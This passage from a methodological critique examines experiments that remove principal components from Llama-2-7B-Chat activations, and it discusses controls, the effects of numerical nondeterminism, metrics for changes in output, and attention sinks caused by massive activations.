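| Alpaca (instructions) | 0.413 | 0.876 |
| Dolly (instructions) | 0.860 | 0.905 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.907 | 0.882 |
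| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.945 | 0.939 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 0.868 | 0.931 |

The weak result for Alpaca in the smaller model improves to 0.788 with the top four components, though agreement is easier to find if K can vary with the dataset. The paper concludes that shifts in the second and third components account for most of the change between layers.

Some of this agreement follows from how the measures are defined. CKA weights components by their eigenvalues, so the leading components largely determine it in any model where a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. The correlations are therefore good evidence that the high-variance directions shift around layer 12, but they give little information about the thousands of lower-variance directions, which could change a great deal without noticeably changing CKA.

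A drop in CKA also need not mean that a layer does something new with the text. Suppose activations vary equally along two directions, and the next layer multiplies the coordinate along one of them by ten. The activations keep all their information about each prompt, but CKA between the two layers falls to 0.71. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that two networks can represent exactly the same function with the same essential features while their raw linear CKA stays well below 1, because rescaled, duplicated or redundant features change the score. Layer 12 was a reasonable place to look, but its low CKA is not independent evidence that the model moves from reasons to conclusions there.

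### What happened to the answers

For the removal itself, Liu and colleagues used questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of common-sense science. They removed the top K components at layer 12 and let the model answer. Their main example shows the following changes as K increases:

| Components removed at layer 12 | Change in the answer |
|---|---|
| First | The usual response format disappears and the model answers directly |
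| Top three | The model gives a rationale for each option and assesses whether it is valid |
| Top ten | Little further change, mostly in phrasing |
| More than ten | The rationales become progressively worse |

They concluded from this that the first component mainly determines the response format, the second and third are key to summarising rationales to reach a conclusion, and components four to ten have little influence.

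The decline beyond ten components, shown in the last row of the table, was expected. Deleting enough of an activation will eventually damage the text whatever the deleted directions encode, so the decline is little evidence about any particular component. Going from three components to ten made little difference in this example, which suggests that the change at K = 3 was not due simply to the number of directions removed. However, the first three components may account for far more of the variance than the next seven, in which case removing those seven was a much smaller edit. Plotting the change in the text against the share of variance removed would help to separate the two explanations.

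### Layers 6 and 20

Liu and colleagues report that the same removal at layer 6 or layer 20 "does not affect the final answers". They treat this as evidence that the effect is specific to the change-point layer.

The strength of that evidence depends on whether "final answers" means the whole text or only the option the model chose. The contrast with layer 12 is much greater if it means the whole text. There may be little contrast if it means only the chosen option, because removing the first component at layer 12 also left the meaning of most answers intact.

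The size of the edit may also differ between layers. The top three components might account for 80% of the variance at one layer and 30% at another, so removing three from each would not be the same intervention. To compare layers fairly, a researcher could report the length of the removed vector as a fraction of the activation's length:

relative size = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

An edit that changes the text when applied at layer 12 but not at layer 6, with a similar relative size at both, would be much stronger evidence. Later layers might still have restored what the edit at layer 6 removed, and the model might already have moved the relevant information to other directions by layer 20.

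Two comparison layers are also too few to show that the effect follows the change points. If it does, it should appear throughout layers 8 to 14 and weaken on either side. Removing the components at each layer in turn would test this. For example, an effect at layers 12 and 16 but not at layer 9 would be consistent with the existing results at layers 6, 12 and 20, but would contradict the link with CKA.

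### The percentages for the first component

Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of removing the first component across a set of responses. After its removal, 87% of responses kept their meaning despite changes in phrasing. They also sorted the responses by looking for stock phrases, such as "Sure!" at the start, and comparing the texts with and without those phrases. They found that 62% changed in their template, 21% were reworded in some other way, and 17% were identical to the originals.

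These figures suggest that removing the first component usually changed the wording but not the meaning. The last three percentages add up to 100%, with no separate category for the 13% of responses whose meaning changed, so it isn't clear which responses they cover. If they cover all responses, the 13% must be among the 83% that were not identical, and roughly one changed response in six also changed in meaning. If they cover only the responses that kept their meaning, template changes make up 54% of all responses, other rewordings 18% and identical texts 15%.

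Liu and colleagues do not give the number of responses, either. The margin of error on the 87% would be about three percentage points each way with 500 responses, and about nine with 50. It is also unclear what "semantic content" covers in a multiple-choice test, since an answer could keep the same option but change the reasoning, or the reverse.

The larger difficulty is that 83% is a strong effect only if other small disturbances would have left the text the same. Du and Khan found that under greedy decoding, even a change of number format can alter many answers, so a small change to the activations in almost any direction might have altered most of Llama-2's. It might also have altered the same part of them, the opening. Openings such as "Sure!" contribute little to the content, and the model may have several almost equally good ways to begin. If so, many kinds of disturbance would change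 the opening first.

Linking the first component specifically to format would require a random-subspace control, in which the same procedure removes randomly chosen directions. Liu and colleagues report none. If random removals of comparable size also changed the template in about 60% of responses, the 62% would reflect how easily removing any directions changes the openings. If they changed it in 5%, the case for the first component would be strong.

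### An example that fits poorly

One example in the appendix, a question about survival in a town, doesn't fit the pattern. Removing the first component barely changed the answer, and removing the top ten added "Sure!" to it.

An unchanged answer alone doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, since 17% of responses were identical after the first component was removed. The "Sure!" added when the top ten components were removed is harder to explain, because those ten include the first. If the first component supplied the template, removing it should reduce the template text in the answer rather than add to it.

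Several components may influence the opening, and some may have opposing effects. Deleting the first might make "Sure!" less likely, while deleting one of the next nine makes it more likely. That would weaken the claim that the first component "predominantly determines" the format. If other components can reverse its effect, the format depends on a combination of directions, and the label should apply to that combination.

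In the summary on the project's web page, Liu and colleagues credit the top three components with summarising rationales and associate the others mainly with formatting and templates. In the published paper, however, they attribute format to the first component. The two versions can't both be right about the first component. The example of the town fits the web page slightly better, because the template changed when the deleted components included some beyond the top three. The same researchers described the same experiment in both ways, which suggests that the changed texts leave a lot of room for interpretation.

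### Summarising, or just a longer answer?

The claim about the second and third components is more ambitious, and the evidence for it is weaker. The percentages concern only the first component, and the evidence for the other two comes from reading examples.

The intact model gives a conclusion, but with three components removed it writes out a rationale for each option instead. The reasoning seems to be that the missing components must have helped turn rationales into a conclusion, so without them the rationales appear unsummarised. This assumes that the intact model had already formed those rationales internally by layer 12 and that the removal only exposed them, which the texts don't show. The edited model may have composed the rationales from scratch, token by token, as it would if a user had asked it to explain each option.

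A simpler reading is that the removal makes answers longer. Chat models have learnt to answer multiple-choice questions in several styles, such as giving just the option, introducing it with a polite phrase, or discussing the options one by one. Removing three components may push the model from one style to another, and the rationales would then come with the new style, as they would if the prompt said "explain your reasoning". On this reading, the components affect format in all the examples and need not have a special role in reasoning. The example gives this some support, because the edited model still considered reasons and drew conclusions from them about whether each option was valid.

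Ordinary experiments could separate the two readings:

| Test with the top three removed | If the components summarise rationales | If their removal lengthens answers |
|---|---|---|
| Put a finished rationale in the prompt and compare the scores of the options | The correct option loses much of its lead | The lead stays about the same |
| Demand a single letter as the answer | Accuracy falls on questions that need several steps | Accuracy holds when the model complies |
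| Ask something with nothing to weigh up, such as the capital of France | The answer stays short | The answer grows |
| Ask the intact model to discuss each option | Its text reaches conclusions that the edited model misses | The two texts look much alike |

The first test is the most direct, because both models see the same rationale and neither has to write one. Suppose the two models gave the same scores on a set of questions before seeing the rationale, and the intact model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 after reading it. A probability of 0.4 from the edited model would favour the idea that it had trouble using the reasons, while 0.88 would favour the simpler explanation. The results could also be mixed, because the components might affect both length and reasoning.

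Another problem with assigning the effect to components two and three is that the removals, as Liu and colleagues describe them, are nested, so the edit with K = 3 also deletes the first component. Comparing K = 1 with K = 3 therefore shows the effect of removing the second and third components from a model that already lacks the first, not what they do in the intact model. The rationales might appear only when all three are missing, or the third alone might be responsible.

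Removing other combinations of components would resolve this. If the rationales still appear when components two and three are removed and the first is left in place, then the first contributes little to the effect. If they appear only when all three are removed, then the effect depends on the three together, and it makes little sense to attribute part of it to format and part to reasoning. Removing the second and the third separately would complete the comparison. For K = 3 there are only seven possible combinations, so testing all of them would take little compute.

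### When the eigenvalues are nearly identical

Liu and colleagues remark that the largest eigenvalues are nearly identical. If this applies to the leading eigenvalues within layer 12, it undermines the names they give to single components, because components with nearly equal eigenvalues are partly arbitrary. A direction that seemed to represent format in one sample might mix format with something else in the next.

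How close is too close depends on the number of prompts. A common approximation puts the sampling error of an eigenvalue at

error ≈ λ √(2/N)

for N independent activations with a roughly bell-shaped distribution. With 500 activations, this is about 6% of the eigenvalue, and with 100 it is about 14%. If the first two eigenvalues differ by less than this, the sample can't reliably tell their components apart.

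The result for the first component is the most open to doubt, although it is the only one supported by percentages. The result for the top three components together could still hold if there is a clear drop between the third and fourth eigenvalues. That drop is worth checking because a fourth component was needed to match CKA on the Alpaca prompts.

The remark would matter less if it compares eigenvalues *between* neighbouring layers. If both layers have equal eigenvalues, the CKA formula implies that any drop must come from the components' directions, which helps explain a change point. On that reading, the first eigenvalue could be nearly the same at layers 12 and 13 and still be much larger than the second. Publishing layer 12's eigenvalues in order would settle the question for that layer, as would computing the components separately on two halves of the prompts.

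### What a repeat of the experiment needs to settle

In their equation for the removal, Liu and colleagues use row i of the matrix U to edit test input i. Only activations in the decomposed table have a row in U, so the data used to compute the components must have included the test inputs. A repeat of the experiment could avoid this overlap by computing the components on half of OpenBookQA and removing them while the model answers the other half.

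The text doesn't specify whether the edit was made once per prompt or at every generated token, though the code would show this. The equation uses a row of U, and a newly generated token has no row in the table, so a literal reading suggests one edit per prompt. But the same removal can be written with V alone, which works for any activation. The text says only that the edited vector goes to the next layer "to continue the generation process", which is compatible with either possibility.

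How to read the examples depends on whether the edit is made once or at every token. If the model starts with "Let's consider each option" after a single edit, ordinary text prediction can produce much of what follows, and the missing components may not be needed to explain how the rationales are written. If the edit is repeated at every token, the model writes the whole rationale without those components at layer 12. The change is then harder to attribute to the opening words, and the worse rationales at large K may come from damage that builds up over the answer.

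It is also unknown whether other models behave the same way. Liu and colleagues compared layers in several models and also tested layer freezing on Llama-2-13B-Chat and Phi-3, but they ran the generation experiment only on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Llama-2-13B-Chat would be the natural next model to test, because its top three components follow CKA closely on all five datasets. Researchers would have to choose the layer by the same rule and fix the categories of change before reading any edited answers. If removing one component again removed the template, and removing three again brought out the rationales, the pattern would hold in more than one model. Researchers would still need the tests on answer length to choose between the two interpretations of the pattern.

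## How to measure changes in deterministic output

Repeating the Llama-2 experiment would produce pairs of answers, one from the intact model and one from the edited model. The number of pairs that differ is not a good measure of how strongly the removal affected the model, and neither is the number of words that differ within each pair. Greedy decoding uses only the top-scoring token, so the text can stay the same even when the scores change a lot. A tiny change in the scores can also swap the top two tokens, after which the rest of the two answers may have little in common.

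### Removing one direction after the last layer

In one case, a short calculation gives the exact effect on the next token. Suppose the researcher removes a single direction v, of length one, from the activation h that leaves the last layer. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix remain. Llama and many other open models use RMS normalisation, which divides the vector by rms(h), the square root of the average of its squared coordinates, and then multiplies each coordinate by a fixed gain. With G for the gains and W for the unembedding matrix, the intact model's scores are

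z = W G h / rms(h)

The removal subtracts c v from h, where c = v · (h − m) is the activation's deviation from the mean along v. The new scores are

z′ = W G (h − c v) / rms(h′) = [rms(h) / rms(h′)] × [z − (c / rms(h)) W G v]

The factor rms(h) / rms(h′) is positive and the same for every token, so it doesn't change the order of the scores. W G v is a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, and the removal subtracts a multiple of this list from the scores. If a is the intact model's top token, it loses to another token b when

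z_a − z_b < (c / rms(h)) × [(W G v)_a − (W G v)_b]

For example, suppose a leads b by 0.4, c / rms(h) is 2, and the entry for a in W G v is 0.3 larger than the entry for b. The right-hand side is then 0.6, so a falls 0.2 behind b and the model picks b, unless a third token now scores higher than both. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the length of h is 64 times rms(h), so the removed vector is only about 3% as long as the activation.

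With a lead of 0.7, the same removal would not have changed the token. The effect also depends on the sign of c, so if c / rms(h) were −2, the lead of 0.4 would grow to 1. Because c averages zero over the sample, the removal favours a on some prompts and b on others. Averaging the signed changes over prompts can therefore hide an effect that changes many of the texts.

Du and Khan prove the same condition for any disturbance of the scores: a token overtakes the top token exactly when it gains on it by more than the original lead. Their measurements on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, show that the size of the disturbance may have little to do with whether an answer changes. When they switched between two 16-bit number formats, 59 of 100 answers changed. Near the end of the network, the switch moved the activations by an average of 1.02 for the answers that changed and 1.14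 for those that didn't. The model had been nearly undecided where answers changed, with the top token leading by 0.04 on average, compared with 5.7 for the other answers.

### Why earlier layers have no such formula

A removal at layer 12 changes the input to twenty more layers. Each of them rescales its input, computes attention weights with a softmax and passes the result through a non-linear feed-forward network, so the effect on the scores is no longer a fixed list multiplied by c. For a very small c, one can approximate it as

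change in lead ≈ −c × slope

where the slope is the rate at which the lead changes as the layer-12 activation moves along v. Software can compute the slope for each prompt. But the leading components are by definition the directions with the largest typical c, which is where such an approximation is least reliable.

Some researchers multiply a direction from an earlier layer by the unembedding matrix anyway, and look at the tokens with the highest scores. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) does this for ten principal components related to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The top tokens included words such as "reasoning" and "rationale" at one end of the components, and agreement words such as "indeed" and "sure" at the other, along with code fragments that had no clear connection to sycophancy.

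*Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) provides some basis for reading a direction as a list of tokens. It found that the first layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models turns activations sharply away from the current token and towards the prediction of the next. But the list shows only what the direction contributes directly to the output, not what later layers compute from it. It can suggest what to look for in the edited text, but measuring the effect of removing the direction requires running the model.

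### How often rounding alone changes the text

Near ties are common partly because of the number formats. The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125. Two tokens with exact scores of 20.05 and 20.00 both round to 20, and the software breaks the tie by an arbitrary rule. Adding numbers in a slightly different order may make one score 0.125 higher than the other.

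*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example of this. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a difference of 0.125 in their scores. In another run of the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged.

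The number of requests that a server processes together can be enough to change the output. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

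Thinking Machines found that such differences arise because the batch size varies with the load on the server, and the standard routines add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. Many engineers instead blame processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines found that this plays no part in a typical run of a language model, where the same batch gives the same result each time. When they replaced the standard routines with ones that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased generation time from 26 to 42 seconds.

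Khan and Kumar R (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, measured several such changes separately. They let Qwen3-0.6B write up to 128 tokens per prompt in bfloat16, one token at a time, and compared these reference texts with texts from other ways of running the model:

| Difference from the reference run | Texts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (a repeat) | 0 of 60 |
| Model checks four guessed tokens at once | 90 of 150 |
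| Prompts padded to a multiple of 64 tokens | 102 of 150 |
| Four prompts processed together | 104 of 150 |

Turning the key-value cache on or off can also change the output. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, ran Llama-2-7B and two other models with the cache on and with it off. In the 16-bit format float16, every pair of texts differed, even with greedy decoding, but in 32-bit arithmetic the differences in token choice disappeared. Researchers sometimes switch the cache off in removal experiments to make editing simpler. If they leave it on for the intact model, every answer could change even if they removed nothing.

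### The unedited baseline

The baseline for a count of changed texts is the number that change when the unedited run is repeated. The repeat has to use the same hardware, number format, batch size, padding and cache setting as the edited run. It should also go through the editing code with the subtraction switched off, since that code may change how the software computes the rest of the model. On a shared server, where the batch size varies with other people's requests, one repeat before the edited run and one after it give a better idea of the variation.

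In a well-controlled setup, the number of repeats that change should be zero, as it was for Khan and Kumar R. By their 95% interval, sixty repeats without a change are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. If 5% of texts change after a removal, sixty repeats are therefore too few to rule out rounding as the cause.

If a plain repeat changes no texts, any differences after the edit were caused by the edit, but this doesn't show that its effect was specific. In Qwen3-0.6B, a repeat changed nothing, yet processing four prompts together changed 69% of the texts, even though this removes no concept from the model. The template percentages for Llama-2's first component are hard to interpret for the same reason. A count of changed texts needs to be compared with both a plain repeat and a random-subspace control.

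### Comparing predictions on a fixed text

Teacher forcing avoids the problem of diverging texts, because both models read the same fixed text, usually the intact model's own answer. With p_t for the intact model's next-token probabilities at position t and q_t for the edited model's, the KL divergence at that position is

KL(p_t ‖ q_t) = Σ p_t(w) log [p_t(w) / q_t(w)]

where the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary. Averaging over positions gives one number for the answer. Chodavarapu and Xu also use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average. It has an upper limit, so a few extreme positions can't dominate the result as they can with KL divergence.

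The following table applies the removal from the worked example, which takes 0.6 off the top token's lead, to a vocabulary of just two tokens:

| Lead before | Lead after | Does the token change? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | Yes | 0.044 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | No | 0.042 |
| 5.0 | 4.4 | No | 0.0015 |

KL divergence is almost the same in the first two cases, though the text changes in only one of them. This makes it a better measure of the effect on the model's predictions than a comparison of texts. But it is thirty times smaller in the last case, where the scores moved just as much, because the model was already almost certain. A text full of predictable tokens will therefore have a low average KL divergence even if the removal shifts the scores everywhere. Recording the change in the lead as well shows these shifts.

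A single change is meaningful only if it is larger than rounding could produce. Khan and Kumar R fed the same text through two ways of running Qwen3-0.6B and measured how much the gap between the leading token and any close rival narrowed. At 99% of 5,253 positions, it narrowed by no more than 0.375. In a similar setup, a single shift of 0.2 could be due to rounding, while one of 0.6 would stand out. Averaging over many positions can reveal smaller shifts if they consistently favour the same kind of token.

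Teacher forcing doesn't show what happens after the edited model's output diverges, because the researcher feeds it a text that it may never write itself. A second comparison on the edited model's answer covers part of this. An average also hides where the change occurred. An average divergence of 0.05 over a hundred tokens could come from a small change at each token or from a divergence of 5 at the first one, so the researcher needs to look at the value at each position. The edit must also act at the same positions as during generation, and both models must process the text in passes of the same size, because scoring a whole text at once rounds differently from scoring it token by token.

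### Where the texts diverge

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) defines the first-divergence index as the first position at which two greedy texts have different tokens, or infinity if the texts are identical. The paper treats this as the only event that matters because one changed token separates the texts for good. That makes sense when the goal is identical outputs, but it is too strict for a removal experiment, where a changed token may not change the meaning. For example, all 1,000 answers about Feynman placed his birth in New York City, even though their wording differed.

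An early divergence does not necessarily indicate a strong effect, because the top candidate tokens may have been nearly tied early in the answer. Longer answers are also more likely to diverge. When Qwen3-0.6B checked four guessed tokens at once, 32% of its texts had diverged by token 64 and 60% by token 128. If the risk per token were constant, the 32% figure would imply that about 95% of texts diverge by token 500. Shares of changed texts are therefore comparable only if the answers have the same maximum length.

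The intact model's lead at the point of divergence is more informative, and recording it takes almost no extra work. Khan and Kumar R found that all 296 first divergences in their three altered runs happened where the lead was 0.375 or less, although only 11% of positions had such a small lead. If an edited model mostly diverges at positions like these, its texts resemble those produced after any slight disturbance. If it often diverges where the intact model had a lead of 3 or 4, the removal has changed token choices that rounding would not have changed.

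### Answers and meaning

Accuracy is the obvious measure for a multiple-choice test. It is unaffected by rewording that doesn't change the answer, which is common. When Du and Khan switched number formats, TinyLlama produced identical text on 41% of mathematics problems and the same final number on 58%. A larger model produced identical text on only 26% of programming tasks, but 98% of its programs gave the same result when run.

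Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. On 100 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B got 27 right in one format and 28 in another. Nine were right only in the first and ten only in the second, so 19 answers changed between right and wrong. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right therefore need separate counts. If a removal makes 20 right answers wrong and five wrong answers right, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time (the exact McNemar test). If it makes 12 right answers wrong and 13 wrong answers right, it has affected the same number of answers without lowering accuracy.

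Format can also distort measured accuracy. A program that searches for "The answer is" will mark a correct answer as missing if the model no longer writes that phrase after the removal. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) used a second language model to extract the final answers, which handles varied wording better but can make mistakes. Another method is to end both prompts with "The answer is" and compare the scores of the letters A to D. This measures which option scores highest without a rationale, so it can't replace measuring the accuracy of the full answers.

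Taking stock phrases out of the answers, as Liu and colleagues did, makes their meaning easier to compare, but the result depends on which phrases are listed. If the list includes "Sure!" but not "Certainly!", replacing one with the other will look like a change of content. To avoid choosing phrases that suit the result, a researcher can write the list from a separate set of answers generated with all components left in, before reading any generated with components removed. The researcher also needs to define "same meaning". For a multiple-choice science question, the definition could require the same option and the same main reason, recorded separately, so that a correct answer with a new and false reason doesn't count as unchanged.

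Automatic similarity scores are a weak measure of changes in output. A score based on shared words or topic would rate "Copper is a good conductor" and "Copper is not a good conductor" as close, even though they contradict each other.

### Length, repetition and blind judgement

Length is easy to measure and helps test the suspicion that removing components simply makes answers longer. But it can also vary greatly when the activations are not edited. Yuan and colleagues ran each model in twelve configurations that differed in the type and number of processors and in batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning, the standard deviation of answer length on competition mathematics problems averaged about 9,200 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers more directly, it averaged about 210. A maximum length also hides differences in how long the answers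 that reach it would have been.

Repetition helps to detect damage. One measure is the share of three-word sequences that have already occurred in the text:

repetition = 1 − (distinct sequences / all sequences)

The nine words "the metal is the metal is the metal is" contain seven three-word sequences, of which only three are distinct, so the other four count as repetition, giving a score of 57%. An answer that goes through four options with "This option is incorrect because" also scores fairly high, though it may be a good answer. A fluent but nonsensical answer can score zero. The intact model may sometimes loop under greedy decoding too, so its score is the baseline for comparison.

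None of these measures would detect a change from giving a conclusion to weighing up reasons, which is what Liu and colleagues thought they saw. A human or a language model has to read the texts to judge that. The judge should not know which text came from the edited model, and the categories should be fixed beforehand. The judge should also see pairs of intact answers from two configurations, and pairs from random removals, to measure how often it finds a "change of reasoning" when no leading component is missing. A language model judge may favour the first or the longer text, so it should see each pair in both orders.

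Having two judges classify the pairs separately tests whether the categories are clear. Suppose they agree on 80% of pairs, and each assigns 70% of pairs to "format" and 30% to "reasoning". They would agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), so their agreement beyond chance is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 52% of the possible maximum. That is too low to support fine distinctions between components. Even perfect agreement on how to classify the texts would not show why the edited model wrote them.

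### Forcing the original opening

Suppose the intact model writes "The correct answer is C", while the edited model writes "Let's consider each option" followed by four short rationales. The removal may only have made "Let's" slightly more likely than "The" as the first token, since any chat model would probably continue from "Let's" in much the same way. A judge would still reasonably report a change of reasoning style.

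Bigelow and colleagues show that a single token can change the final answer of an unedited model, GPT-3.5. They generated an answer, replaced each token in turn with every alternative that had a probability of at least 5%, and let the model continue 30 times from each. In one question about an actress, the correct answer was the most likely until token 34, where the model wrote the wrong first name. After that, it almost always gave the wrong answer. In a mathematics problem, the choice between an opening bracket and the word "by" changed the most likely result from $3,528 to $504. They found at least one such abrupt shift in 43% of the questions from a general knowledge test and 27% of those from a school mathematics test, but in none of the questions about coin flips.

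The same method can separate a changed opening from a changed way of reasoning. The researcher makes one model start with the other's opening words and then lets it continue by greedy decoding:

| Model | Forced opening | If only the opening changed | If the removal also affects later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | "The correct answer is" | Short answer | Rationales still appear |
| Intact | "Let's consider each option" | Rationales | Shorter or different rationales |

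Starting the edited model's response with the intact model's opening is the more decisive test. Most chat models will discuss the options after "Let's consider each option", so rationales from the intact model show only that this opening is enough to produce them. If the edited model gives a short answer on 90 of 100 prompts when given the intact model's opening, the opening accounts for most of the apparent change in reasoning. If it still adds rationales on 90 of them, the removal affects more than the first few words.

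The forced opening must stop before the answer, because an opening such as "The correct answer is C" largely determines what the model writes next. The removal must also stay active while the model processes the forced words, at the same positions as before. Otherwise the cached keys and values for those words would come from the intact model, which would partly undo the removal. It also helps to record the probability that the edited model gives to the forced words. The model could easily have written an opening with a probability of 0.3, but one with a probability of 0.0001 may make it behave oddly just because the text is so unlikely.

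Sometimes the texts diverge again after the forced opening. Teacher forcing the edited model along the whole intact answer then counts the positions where the removal changed the top token. If the edited model's top token differs from the intact answer at one position out of 200, forcing that token is enough to recover the entire answer, apart from rounding effects. If it differs at 40 positions spread over the text, the removal changed far more than the opening, and a good next step is to check what the tokens at those positions have in common.

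## Why the first component may reflect attention sinks

Removing PC1 can change a model's text far more than removing a random direction does, without revealing much about what PC1 represents. In the middle layers of many models, a few tokens have massive activations that account for nearly all the variance in a sample. PC1 then mainly separates those tokens from the rest, and removing it disrupts the model's attention.

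### How a token gets a massive activation

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces these values through Llama-2-7B, counting each layer's attention part and feed-forward network as separate blocks. The extreme values first appear at block 4 of 64, the feed-forward network of layer 2, which writes them into a few coordinates of the residual stream. Later blocks typically change these coordinates by amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller. The values therefore persist until block 62, the feed-forward network of layer 31, adds similar values with the opposite sign and cancels them.

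Liu and colleagues edited layers 6, 12 and 20 of the chat version of this model, all within that range. If the chat version behaves the same way, massive activations are present at all three layers, so their presence alone can't explain why removal had an effect only at layer 12.

For each affected coordinate, block 4 computes approximately

output ≈ λ (s · h)²

where h is the normalised input, s is a direction of length one and λ is very large. Because of the square, an input with a cosine of 0.9 to s produces 81 times the output of an input with a cosine of 0.1. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

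The first token's vector aligns with s because the token can attend only to itself. Attention therefore multiplies the vector by the same matrix in every text, which moves it towards s. In Llama-2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations in the first position, but only a few, mainly full stops and line breaks, did so at later positions. In several attention heads (the parallel units of a layer's attention part) in the early layers, a full stop attends mostly to itself, much like a first token.

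The exact positions depend on the model and on the start marker, a special token that some models expect at the beginning of a text. *House of Cards* (2024) found massive activations in Llama-2-7B at the first token and the first delimiter, such as a full stop. When a start marker was added, the massive activation on the first word moved to the marker, while the full stop kept its own. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that adding the marker did not change the affected positions in Llama-2-7B.

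*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have massive activations only when the marker is present. This fits Delisle and Tan's measurements of Gemma-2-2B, in which PC1 held 77% of the variance with the marker and 9% without it.

### How massive activations create sinks

Each layer normalises a token's vector before computing its key. Suppose a token has values of 1,000 and 500 in two coordinates and about 1 in the other 4,094. RMS normalisation turns these into roughly 57, 29 and 0.06. A token with values of 2,000 and 1,000 in the same two coordinates would also end up with 57 and 29. Normalisation therefore removes most of the difference between the two tokens, so they get nearly the same key.

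In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this constant key better than they match other keys. The token with this key then attracts much of the head's attention whatever the text, which makes it an attention sink. A sink can be useful because a head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token holds relevant information. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes attention to the start marker as roughly a way for the head to do nothing, because the marker's value vector is close to zero.

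Losing the sink can therefore do a lot of damage. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the sink and the sink's key becomes ordinary, the total weight on the other tokens rises from 10% to nearly 100%, so the head adds almost ten times as much of their values to the residual stream.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the connection in Llama-3-8B by deleting the first feed-forward network's update to the start marker only. The marker's norm then stayed within twice that of other tokens, rather than growing to a hundred or more times theirs. The share of heads in each layer that gave the marker at least 30% of their attention on average fell from 85–100% to zero. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B, massive activations build up in more than one stage, and deleting a single stage had only part of the effect on the activations' variation.

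However, a model trained with a different design can have sinks without massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a 7-billion-parameter model with the standard design had a largest activation of 3,818 and a sink ratio (a measure of how common sinks are) of 46%. Adding a normalisation step at the output of each block reduced the largest activation to 520 but left the sink ratio at 45%. Replacing the usual normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately gave a largest activation of 153 and a sink ratio of 61%. All three models predicted text about equally well. So a model can have attention sinks even if PC1 has an unremarkable share of the variance. In a finished model such as Llama-3-8B, though, the sink depends on the massive activation that the model learnt to use.

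### Why so few tokens determine PC1

A theorem by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues shows how one huge vector dominates the decomposition. For a table of activations without centring, let M be the squared length of the huge vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then the largest singular value satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the huge one. With one activation of length 100 and 99 of length 1, M is 10,000 and R is 99. The top direction then accounts for at least 99% of the total squared length, even if α is zero.

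Centring the activations doesn't prevent this. Suppose a fraction f of the tokens lies together at a distance A from the centre of the ordinary tokens, where one unit is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an ordinary token from that centre. PC1's share of the variance is then approximately

share ≈ f A² / (f A² + 1)

If 1% of the tokens lie 100 units away, PC1's share is 99%. Even at 10 units, it is 50%.

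In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan examined, the first component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, depending on the model. In Pythia-160M, its share was 5% for the initial token vectors, 59% after the third layer and 93% after the fourth, then fell back to 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, the share stayed at about 4% to 5% throughout, so the model acquires the dominant component during training.

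In Qwen-2.5-7B, unlike Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 keeps its large share even without the first position, probably because Qwen also has massive activations at later positions. In one sample, 1.9% of its tokens had extreme norms, but first tokens make up only about 1.3% of texts of this length. Extreme-norm tokens at other positions therefore make up roughly 0.6% of the sample. If they lie as far out as the first tokens, the formula gives PC1 a share of 99.7% without the first position, which matches the measurement.

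### Removing PC1 from the middle layer

Delisle and Tan then removed PC1 at the middle layer and measured cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. The unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat means that this probability typically falls by a factor of 2.7. They set the coordinate along PC1 either to its mean over all tokens or to its mean at the same position in the text, and also removed random directions for comparison:

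| Model | Unedited | PC1 set to its mean | PC1 set to its mean at that position | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 2.599 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 2.585 |
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 3.938 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | 3.089 | 2.761 | 2.759 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.149 | 3.694 | 3.292 | 3.162 |
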